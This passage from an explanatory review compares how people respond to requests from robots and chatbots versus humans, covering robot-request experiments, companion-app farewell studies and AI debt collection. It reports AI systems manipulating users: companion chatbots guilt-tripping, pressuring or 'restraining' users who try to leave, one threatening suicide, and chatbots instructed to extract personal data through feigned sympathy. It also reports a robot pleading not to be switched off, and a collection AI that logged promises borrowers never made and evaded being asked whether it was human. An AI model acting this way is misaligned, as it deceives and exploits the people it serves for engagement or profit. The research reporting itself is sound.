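The comparison with human askers is weaker still. The earlier experiments, which Robert Cialdini's team began in the 1970s, mostly asked people to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre, which sounds less enjoyable than cooking German dishes or exploring the Harz mountains. Every participant in Goslar had also already agreed to talk to a robot. The robot asked only whether they could imagine helping "in principle", so some may have said yes for fun, without intending to volunteer for two years.

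Of the 40 people in Goslar who turned down the robot's large request, 31 also turned down the small one. Newark and colleagues suspected that refusing another person twice is uncomfortable, but few people in Goslar seem to have minded refusing the robot twice.

People sometimes seem to feel they owe a machine something. In an experiment by B. J. Fogg that Büttner and colleagues describe, 76 people worked on a task with a computer that was either more or less helpful. The computer then asked for help creating a colour palette. Those who had worked with the more helpful computer were willing to spend more time on the palette. But that computer had done something useful for them, while the robot in Goslar had only withdrawn a request for two years of people's time. Paying people for a favour may not create a sense of debt either. When a robot offered people extra money for a small favour during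 a game of rock, paper, scissors, they helped it less with a later task than people who had done the favour for free.

### Robots asking strangers for help

In most of these experiments, people had already agreed to take part, or at least to talk to a robot. Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *I Can't Help Myself!*, tested people who had agreed to neither. The researchers drove a robot, a screen on wheels with a basket of items to deliver, around two university buildings and had it approach people and say, "Hi, can I ask for directions?" If someone agreed, it asked the way to somewhere nearby, such as a lift or a water fountain.

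In some sessions, the screen showed the face of the researcher operating the robot, and people heard the researcher's normal voice. In others, the screen showed only a sound wave and software made the voice robotic, so the robot seemed to be acting on its own. People gave directions in response to 34 of 51 requests (67%) when the face was visible and 34 of 151 (23%) when it wasn't. They also went beyond the request, for example by offering to walk with the robot or open a door, in 26% of conversations when they saw the face and 3% when the robot seemed autonomous.

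These percentages are approximate, because some people answered in groups and the two versions ran in separate sessions. Still, hiding the operator's face cut compliance by about two-thirds, even though the favour was tiny and the opening words were the same. That is hard to reconcile with a strong form of CASA, in which spoken requests automatically trigger the courtesy people owe each other.

Some people may not have understood that the robot was talking to them. Its screen went black whenever the operator was silent, and most passers-by would not expect a delivery robot to start a conversation. Babel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which very few people helped a robot, and participants said they had not understood its behaviour. Confusion would lower compliance for reasons unrelated to manners.

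Srinivasan and Takayama had found nearly the opposite in a laboratory. Their 48 participants were almost 50% faster to help a robot when they believed it was autonomous than when they thought a person was operating it. Liang and colleagues had expected the same pattern and suggest that the different task or type of robot might explain why they did not see it. The setting may also matter, because laboratory participants mostly expect to help, so a researcher can measure how quickly they do it, while people in a corridor can just keep walking.

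The refusals were often polite. Some people ignored the robot, but most of those who answered said "no", "I'm sorry" or "I don't know". People can therefore be polite to a robot and still not do what it asks. Others took photos, and one person hid while a companion dealt with the request. The rudest response came from someone who met the version with a human face on the screen, looked at the operator, swore and told the "evil robot" to die.

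Robots that work in public need help repeatedly, and politeness may not keep people helpful for long. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) warn that a robot may annoy people if it asks too often or at the wrong moment. In the virtual-reality experiment with the cleaning robot, most versions of the request worked less well the second time.

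### Asking for access, secrets or mercy

Giving directions takes little effort and rarely does harm, but letting an unknown robot into a locked building is riskier. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Serena Booth and colleagues placed a robot outside a secure student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the researchers disguised it as a food-delivery robot from an invented start-up, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in.

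Courtesy does not explain this pattern well. A person alone at the door can't leave the request to someone else, so they should feel more pressure to respond than someone in a group. Groups may have felt safer, or found the robot more entertaining. The food delivery probably worked because it gave the robot a believable reason to be there, and the people who let it in may have thought they were helping another resident get dinner. If that is why it worked, a plausible story would be more useful to an attacker than good manners.

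People will also follow strange instructions from a robot. Büttner and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants watered a plant with orange juice because a robot asked them to. They may have trusted the robot's judgment or assumed that the researchers had a reason for the request. Either way, their compliance in an experiment is weak evidence that people would do the same at home.

Robots can also ask people not to do something. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Aike Horstmann and colleagues told participants that they could switch off a small humanoid robot after working with it. With some participants, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was afraid of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on. Some said they felt sorry for it, and others did not want to act against its will.

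Respecting what another person wants is part of courtesy, so the second reason is closer to a courtesy obligation than anything the students with the questionnaire said. But people lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and the researchers had let them choose. Pity may also have influenced them more than manners did, since the robot claimed to be frightened. Even so, 30 of the 43 switched it off.

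Chatbots based on large language models can ask for things more flexibly, because they respond to what each person says. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Xiao Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different hidden instructions. Chatbots instructed to extract personal information got significantly more of it than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective approach was reciprocal. The chatbot offered sympathy, shared relatable stories and reassured people that it would not judge them. People also saw little risk in talking to it.

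This is the clearest sign so far that a language model can use social habits to get information that people might otherwise keep to themselves. A sympathetic reply gives the user something, as Fogg's helpful computer did, and people may feel they should be open in return. But they may also have talked more because they enjoyed the conversation or trusted the chatbot. And people who do not notice that they are giving anything away are not doing so to avoid being rude, because they do not see anything to refuse.

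### Compliance rates side by side

The requests in the table differ so much that a higher compliance rate in one row does not mean the machine was more persuasive. Comparisons within a row are more useful, and only a few rows include a human making the request.

| Request | Cost to the person | Compliance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a 300-question form (Faber and colleagues) | Time, but free to stop after every 25 questions | 77% for the short robot | 68% for the tall robot; no human asker |
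| Let a robot take the lift first (Babel and colleagues) | A 30-second wait, in an online study | 62–83% after a polite request | 50–65% after an order; 34–48% before the robot spoke |
| Step aside for a cleaning robot in virtual reality | Interrupting a task | About 40–60% | Different wordings, with no reliable difference |
| Volunteer at one two-hour event (Büttner and colleagues) | Two hours, agreed only in principle | 51% when the robot asked only this | 23% among people who had refused a larger request; 17–33% for human askers with a different request |
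| Give directions (Liang and colleagues) | A few moments | 23% for a seemingly autonomous robot | 67% when the operator's face was visible |
| Let a robot into a dormitory (Booth and colleagues) | Little effort, but a security risk | 19% of people who were alone | 71% of groups; 76% of people alone when it posed as a food-delivery robot |
| Leave a robot switched on (Horstmann and colleagues) | None | 30% of those who heard it plead | People whose robot did not plead |

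## What happens when a chatbot makes leaving feel rude?

Many companion apps, whose chatbots act as a friend or romantic partner, respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. Goodbyes are a better test of exploitation than most of the experiments with robots, because the users have already said they want to leave. If they keep writing, the chatbot's reply has probably changed what they do.

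In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues recorded how popular companion apps reply to a goodbye, then tested the same kinds of reply in experiments. The main finding of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) is that manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer, but not because people enjoyed them. Courtesy seems to have contributed, though probably less than curiosity.

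### Why people say goodbye to software

People usually end a conversation by signaling that they want to go, giving the other person a chance to add something, and then exchanging goodbyes. Skipping these steps threatens the other person's positive face, because it suggests that their company no longer matters. In Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), De Freitas described farewells as tense for this reason. People want to leave but stay to be polite, and they may say goodbye ten times before they go.

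An app's user can close the window without saying goodbye. Even so, users of three companion apps said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the data set, and in more than half of the longest ones on some apps. Perhaps people feel more obliged to a chatbot the longer they talk to it, or perhaps those who have long conversations are more attached to it to begin with. Most conversations ended without a goodbye, so many users feel free to leave without one.

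Saying goodbye also alerts the app that the user is about to leave. As De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment to delay the user. The app can try this only with users who say goodbye, since those who just close it never see a reply.

### How companion apps reply

To see how the apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. This gave them 1,200 real app replies to staged goodbyes.

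Five of the apps sent manipulative replies, in 37.4% of conversations on average. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, designed for mental health and wellness, sent none.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. About a third of the replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and another fifth pressed the user with questions. Less often, the chatbot hinted at something worth staying for (16%), described holding the user back (13%) or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%). Some replies combined two tactics.

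These replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. It is less clear whether the companies intended them. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character with a possessive personality may object to a goodbye because that is its role. Training a chatbot to hold people's attention could also unintentionally produce such replies. Flourish shows that a chatbot can accept a goodbye, although its purpose differs from the other five apps'.

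### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

The main experiment tested whether such replies change what people do. In May 2025, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A pop-up then told them that their minimum time was over and they would now send a farewell. They chose and sent one of three ready-made messages, such as "I'm going to head off now".

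Jessie gave one of six randomly assigned replies. An "End Conversation" button then appeared, and anyone who clicked it had to confirm that they wanted to leave. People could also stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for the extra time, but did not mention it in advance, so it could not tempt anyone to stay.

| Type of reply | What Jessie wrote | Messages people sent afterwards (average) | Time they stayed (average) | Polite replies among those who kept writing |
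|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 16 seconds | Not coded |
| Plea not to leave | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 54% |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 55% |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 39% |
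| Physical restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave", then "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 44% |
| Hint of something left to say | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 22% |

All five manipulative replies led people to stay longer and write more than the neutral goodbye did. The increase of up to 14-fold reported by the Harvard Gazette applies only to the hint, which the five manipulative apps used in about 6% of farewells. Weighted by how often the apps used each tactic, the average across the five replies is about 1.5 messages. This is more than six times the average after the neutral goodbye, which was close to zero.

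The neutral goodbye also closed the conversation, while most of the other replies asked a question or left something open. People might have answered any question, even a harmless one about their plans for the evening. Comparing the manipulative replies with a friendly one that asked such a question would have shown how much the manipulation itself added.

Another problem is that participants said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, and some may have been happy to keep chatting. Someone who says goodbye because dinner is ready has a stronger reason to go. On the other hand, people who take online studies for money usually want to finish quickly, so staying did inconvenience them, though only slightly. The plea not to leave kept people only 26 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye did, far less time than it takes to answer 300 questions for a robot.

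### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether a reply changed a feeling and whether that feeling predicted how long people stayed or how much they wrote.

Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people in the chat. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. This pattern fits people sending a quick complaint and then leaving. One asked, "Are you threatening me?", and another told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Many of the extra messages therefore expressed reactance, though an app that counts messages would record them as engagement.

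Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. The lack of a guilt effect is some evidence against politeness as the explanation, since one of the guilt questions asked whether people had felt like apologising to the chatbot for trying to leave. But feeling guilty is different from feeling obliged to be polite, and no question asked whether leaving would have felt rude, so the researchers did not directly test the politeness explanation.

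The best evidence for courtesy is what people wrote. The researchers coded 250 conversations, 50 for each manipulative reply, and could put a conversation in more than one category. They found polite replies in 42.8%, curiosity in 30.5% and a negative reaction in 14.8%. Some people comforted Jessie ("You take care of yourself too"). When grabbed by the arm, one person offered to talk again after eight that evening.

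The researchers coded only conversations in which people kept writing, so the 42.8% figure is not the share of all users who stay out of politeness. It excludes anyone who read the plea and clicked the button without answering, and those people are the most likely to have felt no obligation. The researchers also did not code answers to the neutral goodbye. Many of those answers may have been polite too, in which case the politeness had nothing to do with manipulation.

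Most of the people who kept writing answered Jessie's plea but turned it down. In 75.4% of the coded conversations, they repeated that they were leaving. Similarly, many passers-by said "I'm sorry" to the robot that asked for directions, then walked on.

Polite replies were also most common after the two messages that kept people in the chat for the shortest time, and least common after the hint, which kept them longest. We would expect this if courtesy usually leads to a single softened goodbye. An app can use that extra message to try again, as Jessie did when it asked one person, "Don't I matter to you at all?" But the experiment gives little reason to think that courtesy alone keeps people in a chat with a stranger for long.

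However, the coding may underestimate courtesy among people who got the hint. The researchers found curiosity in all of those conversations, with answers such as "Sure what is it?" A polite person also says this when someone asks to add one more thing, even if they don't care what it is. Giving the other person a chance to finish is part of saying goodbye, so the hint may work partly because ignoring it would be rude.

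### Longer chats and angrier customers

In June 2025, the researchers tested whether the effect depends on a growing relationship. They had 1,160 people talk to the chatbot for either 5 or 15 minutes and then get either the neutral goodbye or the hint. The hint worked equally well after both chat lengths. De Freitas concluded in the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel immune, since even five minutes is enough.

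However, this test covered only the hint, which relies on curiosity and so doesn't need a relationship. A plea such as "I need you" might well become more effective as people get to know the chatbot. Fifteen minutes is also very short compared with the months some people spend with a companion.

The hint again made people more curious without making them expect to enjoy the conversation more. On a 100-point scale, average curiosity was 68 after the hint and between 50 and 52 after the neutral goodbye. But the ratings accounted for only about 0.3 extra messages per person, while the hint had added more than three in the first experiment. The estimate is rough because people who felt curious also tended to expect enjoyment, and the analysis cannot fully separate the two. Still, people may have had other reasons to keep writing. Some may have wanted to let the chatbot finish, and anyone who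 wanted to know what it had to say had to write back.

The last experiment tested whether these tactics could backfire on the company. The researchers asked 1,137 people to imagine using an app from an invented firm, Companiona, and showed them the app's reply to a user who was leaving. Participants then rated, again out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to warn others about it.

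| Reply | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("Okay. That's all for now") | 46 | 35 |
| Hint of something left to say | 43 | 36 |
| Leaving too soon | 48 | 39 |
| Pressure to answer | 60 | 52 |
| Plea not to leave | 70 | 62 |
| Physical restraint | 74 | 67 |

People were also more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued after the plea or the restraint. They were reacting to a short exchange on a screen, and someone who has grown fond of a companion might be more forgiving. But some people who had talked to Jessie reacted the same way. When one participant in the first experiment posted a screenshot on Reddit, others called the chatbot clingy, whiny or possessive.

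The plea therefore seems a poor choice for a company, since it annoyed people and gained less than one extra message per person. The hint gained the most messages, with no measurable penalty. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas attributes this to people being bad at noticing manipulation that works through curiosity. His team's results only partly support that explanation, because participants did rate the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but did not hold it against the company.

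Noticing the manipulation seems to help. De Freitas reports that curiosity does less to keep people in the chat when they see manipulative intent behind a message. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may protect them less. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot but respond socially anyway. Many proposed laws would require reminders that a chatbot is not human, but those reminders could therefore do little to weaken these tactics.

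### When the companion is not a stranger

De Freitas's team was unsure beforehand whether guilt would matter in their experiment, because people usually feel it towards those they are close to. For that reason, the results are weak evidence about users who have spent months with a companion. The evidence on those users comes mostly from interviews, which can show how an obligation feels but not how often it changes what people do.

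Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Several participants described a duty to look after the chatbot's feelings. When one woman said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, it repeatedly asked whether she meant it, and she kept reassuring it. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what had made it worry.

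Another woman's chatbot companion reacted jealously when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she started calling him her "boy best friend", which got a slightly better reaction. Nass hoped to detect this kind of white lie in his students' ratings. Curiosity doesn't easily explain her lie, and she gained little from it beyond avoiding more jealous replies.

Goodbyes were also harder for these users. One woman decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her second-guess everything. When another tried to leave a companion that had become possessive and insulting, it threatened to kill itself. She said this scared her a lot, even though she knew it was not a real person. The companion was based on a book character with a mental illness, so the chatbot may have been playing that part. Fear and concern explain her reaction better than manners do. She has avoided AI relationships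 since.

One woman's AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay the company. Chen and Hiniker call designs like this "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They are a kind of dark pattern, a design that steers users towards what the provider wants instead of what they intended. This one uses people's habit of repairing relationships and, unlike Jessie's plea, which gained 26 seconds, it costs them money.

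A sample of 16 people, recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and by direct contact, cannot show how common such experiences are. People with dramatic stories may also have been more willing to talk. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, so leaving was possible even when it was unpleasant.

Interviews in *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* suggest why the option to leave may not feel like much protection. John, a man with a long-standing AI companion, said that people think they are in control because they can switch it off, but that "it doesn't work that way emotionally". Chloe had argued with her companion and could have clicked a button to get a different answer to a hurtful remark. She didn't, and the companion told her this was because she loved it. Both knew how to end the exchange but lacked the detachment to treat their companion as software.

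*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses real conversations, including some from users who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over a few months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It also tended to be longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The researchers accounted for how far into the conversation each message came, but people who are already absorbed in a chat may both talk about love and keep going. The logs are therefore consistent with the idea that attachment makes it harder to leave, but they don't show that the chatbot's words caused anyone to stay.

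### What later audits add

Audits published in 2026 checked other apps and models for similar designs but did not repeat the farewell test, so the experimental evidence on goodbyes comes mainly from De Freitas's team.

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, the five most-used companion apps that met their criteria. They recorded themselves signing up, using the free features, paying for a subscription and cancelling it, and found dark patterns in all five apps. In HiWaifu, a pop-up suggested talking to similar characters every time they closed a chat. The pop-up gets in the user's way without appealing to courtesy, so a chatbot that acts hurt is only one of the ways a company can delay people who want to leave.

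General-purpose chatbots can also encourage attachment. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI by having another language model play a user who became steadily more attached. When this user treated the chatbot as human, bonded with it and depended on it all at once, six of the eight models encouraged the relationship significantly more than they did in an ordinary conversation. The score counted distress at the end of a session only as one example of unprompted emotional talk, so the results do not show how often these models resist a goodbye.

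Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training choices matter more than model size. This is consistent with the gap between Flourish and the other companion apps. The size of the effects is uncertain, however, because two AI judges scored the conversations and their scores led to opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons.

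The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026) looked at a wider range of tactics. It reviewed earlier lists of dark patterns and identified 37 that could apply to chatbots, including assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The list does not show how often companies use these tactics.

Companies have done little to make leaving an AI companion easier, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026). The paper examined discussions about losing a companion in five Reddit communities and found that no major platform had deliberately designed an ending for these relationships. It proposes endings that give users explicit closure and encourage them to turn to other people. Chen and Hiniker propose more simply that a companion should accept a break-up gracefully.

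## Do people comply less when a machine asks than when a person asks?

In most direct comparisons, people comply less with a machine than with a person, at least when complying means giving something up. The most detailed comparison comes from a Chinese lender that uses both AI and human callers to collect overdue loans. Borrowers called by the AI repaid less, made fewer promises and broke more of the promises they made. Job applicants, however, did slightly better with an AI interviewer than with a human.

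People may comply less with a machine because it is worse at asking, for example because it can't handle an unexpected answer, or because they feel they owe it less. Better technology can remove the first problem, but the second will remain as long as people know they are dealing with a machine.

### A lender with two kinds of caller

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied an online lender whose customers are mostly under 30. When someone misses a monthly payment, the company sends reminders for a day and then starts phoning. Both the AI and the human callers told borrowers what they owed, warned them about late fees and damage to their credit record, and tried to get a promise to pay. The AI recognised speech, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and gave a scripted answer. It was therefore a simple AI agent, and more like the agents now making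 calls than a robot in a corridor is.

The first comparison relies on a company rule. The AI almost always keeps cases with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay, while human callers take over larger ones by the sixth day after the due date. Someone with 299 yuan left is otherwise much like someone with 301, so if repayment jumps at the cutoff, the difference in callers is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Choi and colleagues checked that borrowers on either side of the cutoff had similar ages, education, credit scores and missed payments. Most cases just above the cutoff also started with the AI, so the comparison is mainly between AI calls that continued and AI calls that were followed by human ones.

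The second comparison is a randomised experiment. Each month, the company randomly picked 10% of newly overdue debts above the 300-yuan threshold and randomly split them in half. For one half, the AI made the calls up to day 5 and humans took over on day 6. For the other half, humans made the calls from the start. The analysis covers 147,424 debts, all from people who had fallen behind for the second time.

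The table shows how much of the missed payment the company had collected by each day. Choi and colleagues discounted later payments slightly, because a lender would rather have the money sooner.

| Days after the due date | Near the 300-yuan line: AI only | Near the 300-yuan line: humans by day 6 | Random experiment: AI, then humans from day 6 | Random experiment: humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
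| 2 | 17% | 21% | 18% | 27% |
| 5 | 42% | 47% | 39% | 51% |
| 10 | 58% | 66% | 61% | 64% |
| 30 | 73% | 82% | 73% | 74% |
| 360 | 83% | 88% | 80% | 81% |

Near the 300-yuan threshold, the AI was 9 percentage points behind humans after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year. In the randomized experiment, the gap reached 12 points on day 5. It shrank to 0.8 points by day 30, after humans had taken over, and then barely moved for the rest of the year.

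The first of these gaps reflects more than how people respond to a machine, because human callers also phoned two to four times as often as the machine during the first 25 days. From day 6, they were also more likely to call the borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues. A borrower may well pay to stop calls to these contacts, however they feel about the caller.

The randomized experiment helps rule this out. In April 2022, the company stopped all calls to emergency contacts before day 5. The AI's shortfall by day 4 then fell from about 13 points to 9, so those calls accounted for only part of the gap.

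The AI calls also seem to have made borrowers slightly more likely to miss later payments. Of the borrowers who first heard from the AI, 62.7% missed their next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of those who had dealt only with humans. A difference of one to two percentage points persisted through the next twelve payments. Choi and colleagues think the AI alienated people from the company. When the first human call was weaker, because it came at a weekend or from a new employee, the loss disappeared within days.

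But the company lost only 1 to 1.5 points on the first day with those weak human calls, against 9 with the AI, so an equally ineffective human might do the same lasting damage. Another possible explanation is the company's rule that borrowers who fell behind again on a larger debt got the same kind of first caller as before. Someone who had learnt that only a machine would call in the first few days may have worried less about paying late.

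### Promises to a machine

Choi and colleagues compared the callers more closely using the first call each borrower answered on day 2, when neither kind of caller had much reason to contact anyone else.

| First answered call | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower promised to repay | 44% | 65% |
| Borrower repaid at least part the same day | 27% | 45% |
| Same-day repayment among those who promised | 34% | 54% |
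| Same-day repayment among those who did not promise | 22% | 28% |

After adjusting for the time of the call, the AI's rate of promises to repay was 21 percentage points lower than that of human callers, and its same-day repayment rate was 18 points lower. About the same share of AI and human calls ended within ten seconds, but the AI's calls lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 for human callers.

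The AI logged a promise only if the borrower agreed to pay that day, while human callers also counted promises to pay the next day. This difference exaggerates the gap in promises. It should also have made promises to humans look worse in the third row, yet borrowers still kept more of them on the same day.

The AI also logged some promises that borrowers hadn't made. A research assistant read 100 calls that the AI had marked as containing a promise and found no promise in 16 of them. If borrowers with wrongly logged promises repaid at the same rate as others who hadn't promised, excluding them would raise the repayment rate for promises to the AI from 34% to only about 37%.

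A more serious problem is that human callers checked up on people sooner. They typically rang back after about an hour and a half, while the AI took more than three and a half hours. Fifteen minutes after the first call, about 6% of those who had promised to pay had done so, whether they had spoken to a human or the AI. The payment rates diverged over the rest of the day.

Choi and colleagues estimate that differences in call timing explain about 3 of the 9 points by which the AI trailed on day 2. They based this estimate on a comparison of faster and slower human callers, whose average waits differed by less than 20 minutes, so it may not hold for a wait two hours longer. Still, quicker callbacks seem unlikely to have closed the whole gap.

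Saying yes can also be the easiest way to end a call. One borrower told the AI, "Okay, okay, okay, okay," and it moved on to its closing warning without thanking them. People may answer this way out of courtesy or impatience, without intending to pay. A promise is useful to the company only if the borrower feels bound by it after the call, and people may feel less bound by a promise made to a machine.

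### What the borrowers knew

According to Choi and colleagues, the AI spoke in a synthetic voice that people could easily recognise as not human. But in the sample scripts, the AI does not say that it is a machine. It begins with the borrower's name and goes straight to the debt. When one borrower asked whether the caller was a human or a robot, the AI repeated that the call was a reminder to repay.

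Most borrowers therefore probably knew that a machine was calling, but the company did not systematically vary whether it told them. The experiment compares a recognisable machine with a person who was also more flexible and talked for longer, so it cannot show how much of the gap would remain if the AI were equally good at conversation.

These callers also predate today's voice models. The debts entered collection between April 2021 and late 2022, and the AI gave scripted answers throughout. The company upgraded it five times, mainly so that it would recognise and understand speech better. The most effective upgrade added 3 points to what the AI collected in the first five days, while the average gap with human callers was 12 points. A current model could probably explain a bill or negotiate a date much better, but borrowers still might not keep their promises to it.

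A company may also use machines that get less compliance, because they cost less than people. Once Choi and colleagues subtracted the callers' pay, the gap near the 300-yuan line was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. Human callers remained the better value for larger sums. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compares an AI sales agent with human chat staff on 20 websites. It counts the agent as good enough if the agent loses no more than a tenth of the sales a human would make, because each conversation costs the site much less.

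### When only the label changes

Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the machine the same and changing what people know about it. Xueming Luo and colleagues did this in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), randomly assigning more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. In some of the chatbot calls, the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine.

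Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this before the conversation reduced purchases by about 80%. The fall was smaller if the disclosure came later in the call or if the customer had more experience with AI. Hang-ups did not explain the fall in purchases.

The chatbot was the same in both cases, so its ability cannot explain the difference. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it, as one would expect if they felt less obliged to be courteous. But they also thought it knew less and had less empathy, and people are less likely to want financial advice from a caller who seems ignorant. The calls were highly structured, which suits a chatbot. In a less predictable conversation, customers might have realized they were talking to a machine without being told.

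The effect may also be smaller now, because few people in 2019 had talked to a capable chatbot, and customers with more experience of AI minded the disclosure less. But Choi and colleagues say the calls offered an attractive loan renewal. If people turn down a good offer because a machine makes it, they may be even less willing to do the machine a favour.

*Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a chatbot that asked 790 people to donate part of their $2 study payment to Save the Children. The chatbot appeared as either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)", with the label in front of every message. (It is unrelated to the companion named Jessie in De Freitas's experiments.) Across both labels, 45% of people donated. Human persuaders had got donations from 54% in an earlier study with the same task, but they were also better at the job, since the chatbot sometimes misunderstood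 people and repeated its questions.

The label had surprisingly little effect on whether people believed their partner was human. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36% said afterwards that their partner was human, compared with 34% of those who saw only the name. One explained that the responses were "heartfelt". Evidently, about a third of people can still think a chatbot is human after a company has told them at least ten times in a conversation that it is a machine.

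People's beliefs about whether Jessie was human were a better predictor of whether they donated. Those who thought Jessie was human had about one and a half times the odds of donating as those who did not. Personal questions, such as whether they had children, also worked better on them. People who saw only the name but suspected Jessie was a bot were the least likely to donate.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the sales experiment because Shi and colleagues randomised the label but could not randomise what people believed. A bad conversation may have led someone both to conclude that Jessie was a bot and to lose interest in donating. The same problem affects their analysis of people who believed the label they saw, in which the odds of donating were about 40% lower for those shown "(bot)". Excluding people who did not believe their label leaves two groups that may differ in other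 ways.

An older experiment, Aharoni and Fridlund's *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (2007), comes closer to measuring manners directly. It put 40 students through a mock job interview. All of them heard the same recorded questions in a distorted voice, but half believed the interviewer was a person and half believed it was a computer program. Students who believed it was a person smiled during about 13% of their answers and filled silences in 47%, compared with 8% and 28% for those who believed it was a computer.

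Both groups still formed similar impressions of the interviewer and reported similar emotions. The students seem to have tried harder to please a person, even when they thought no better of the person than of the machine. However, the interviewer didn't ask them for a favour, and with 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences in what they thought of the interviewer.

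### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People are also more willing to take advantage of a machine that has treated them well than of a person who has. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) had people play simple games for small amounts of money. In one, the Trust game, the first player can either end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player.

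75% of second players chose the equal split when a human had trusted them with the decision, compared with 34% when an AI had. Distrust doesn't explain the difference, because people had expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human, and second players already knew it had cooperated when they chose.

Spite doesn't explain it well either. In another game, where players would have earned fewer points by betraying a cooperative partner, 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a human, a difference that could be chance. People took advantage of the AI mostly when they stood to gain, and Karpus and colleagues report that players felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI.

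Nobody in these games asks for anything, so they test whether people return a favour rather than whether they find it hard to refuse a request. They may still help explain why the robot in Goslar gained so little by backing down from its two-year request. The games also leave out the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. An AI player has no use for points, but a charity or lender loses money when people ignore its agent, and people might treat the agent better if they kept that in mind. The Chinese borrowers owed their money to a company, though, and still paid less when an AI asked than when a person did.

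The gap varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). In the Trust game, 56% of second players returned an AI's cooperation and 66% returned a human's. With groups of this size, that difference could be due to chance, although a moderate gap is also possible. In the other game, people cooperated with humans and AI at almost identical rates.

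Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. So the weaker sense of obligation towards machines may depend partly on culture. But if it explains the broken promises in China, it also exists outside Western countries.

### When a machine does as well or better

The best result for a disclosed AI comes from job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The agent disclosed at the start of each interview that it was an AI, according to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*. Human recruiters then reviewed the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer.

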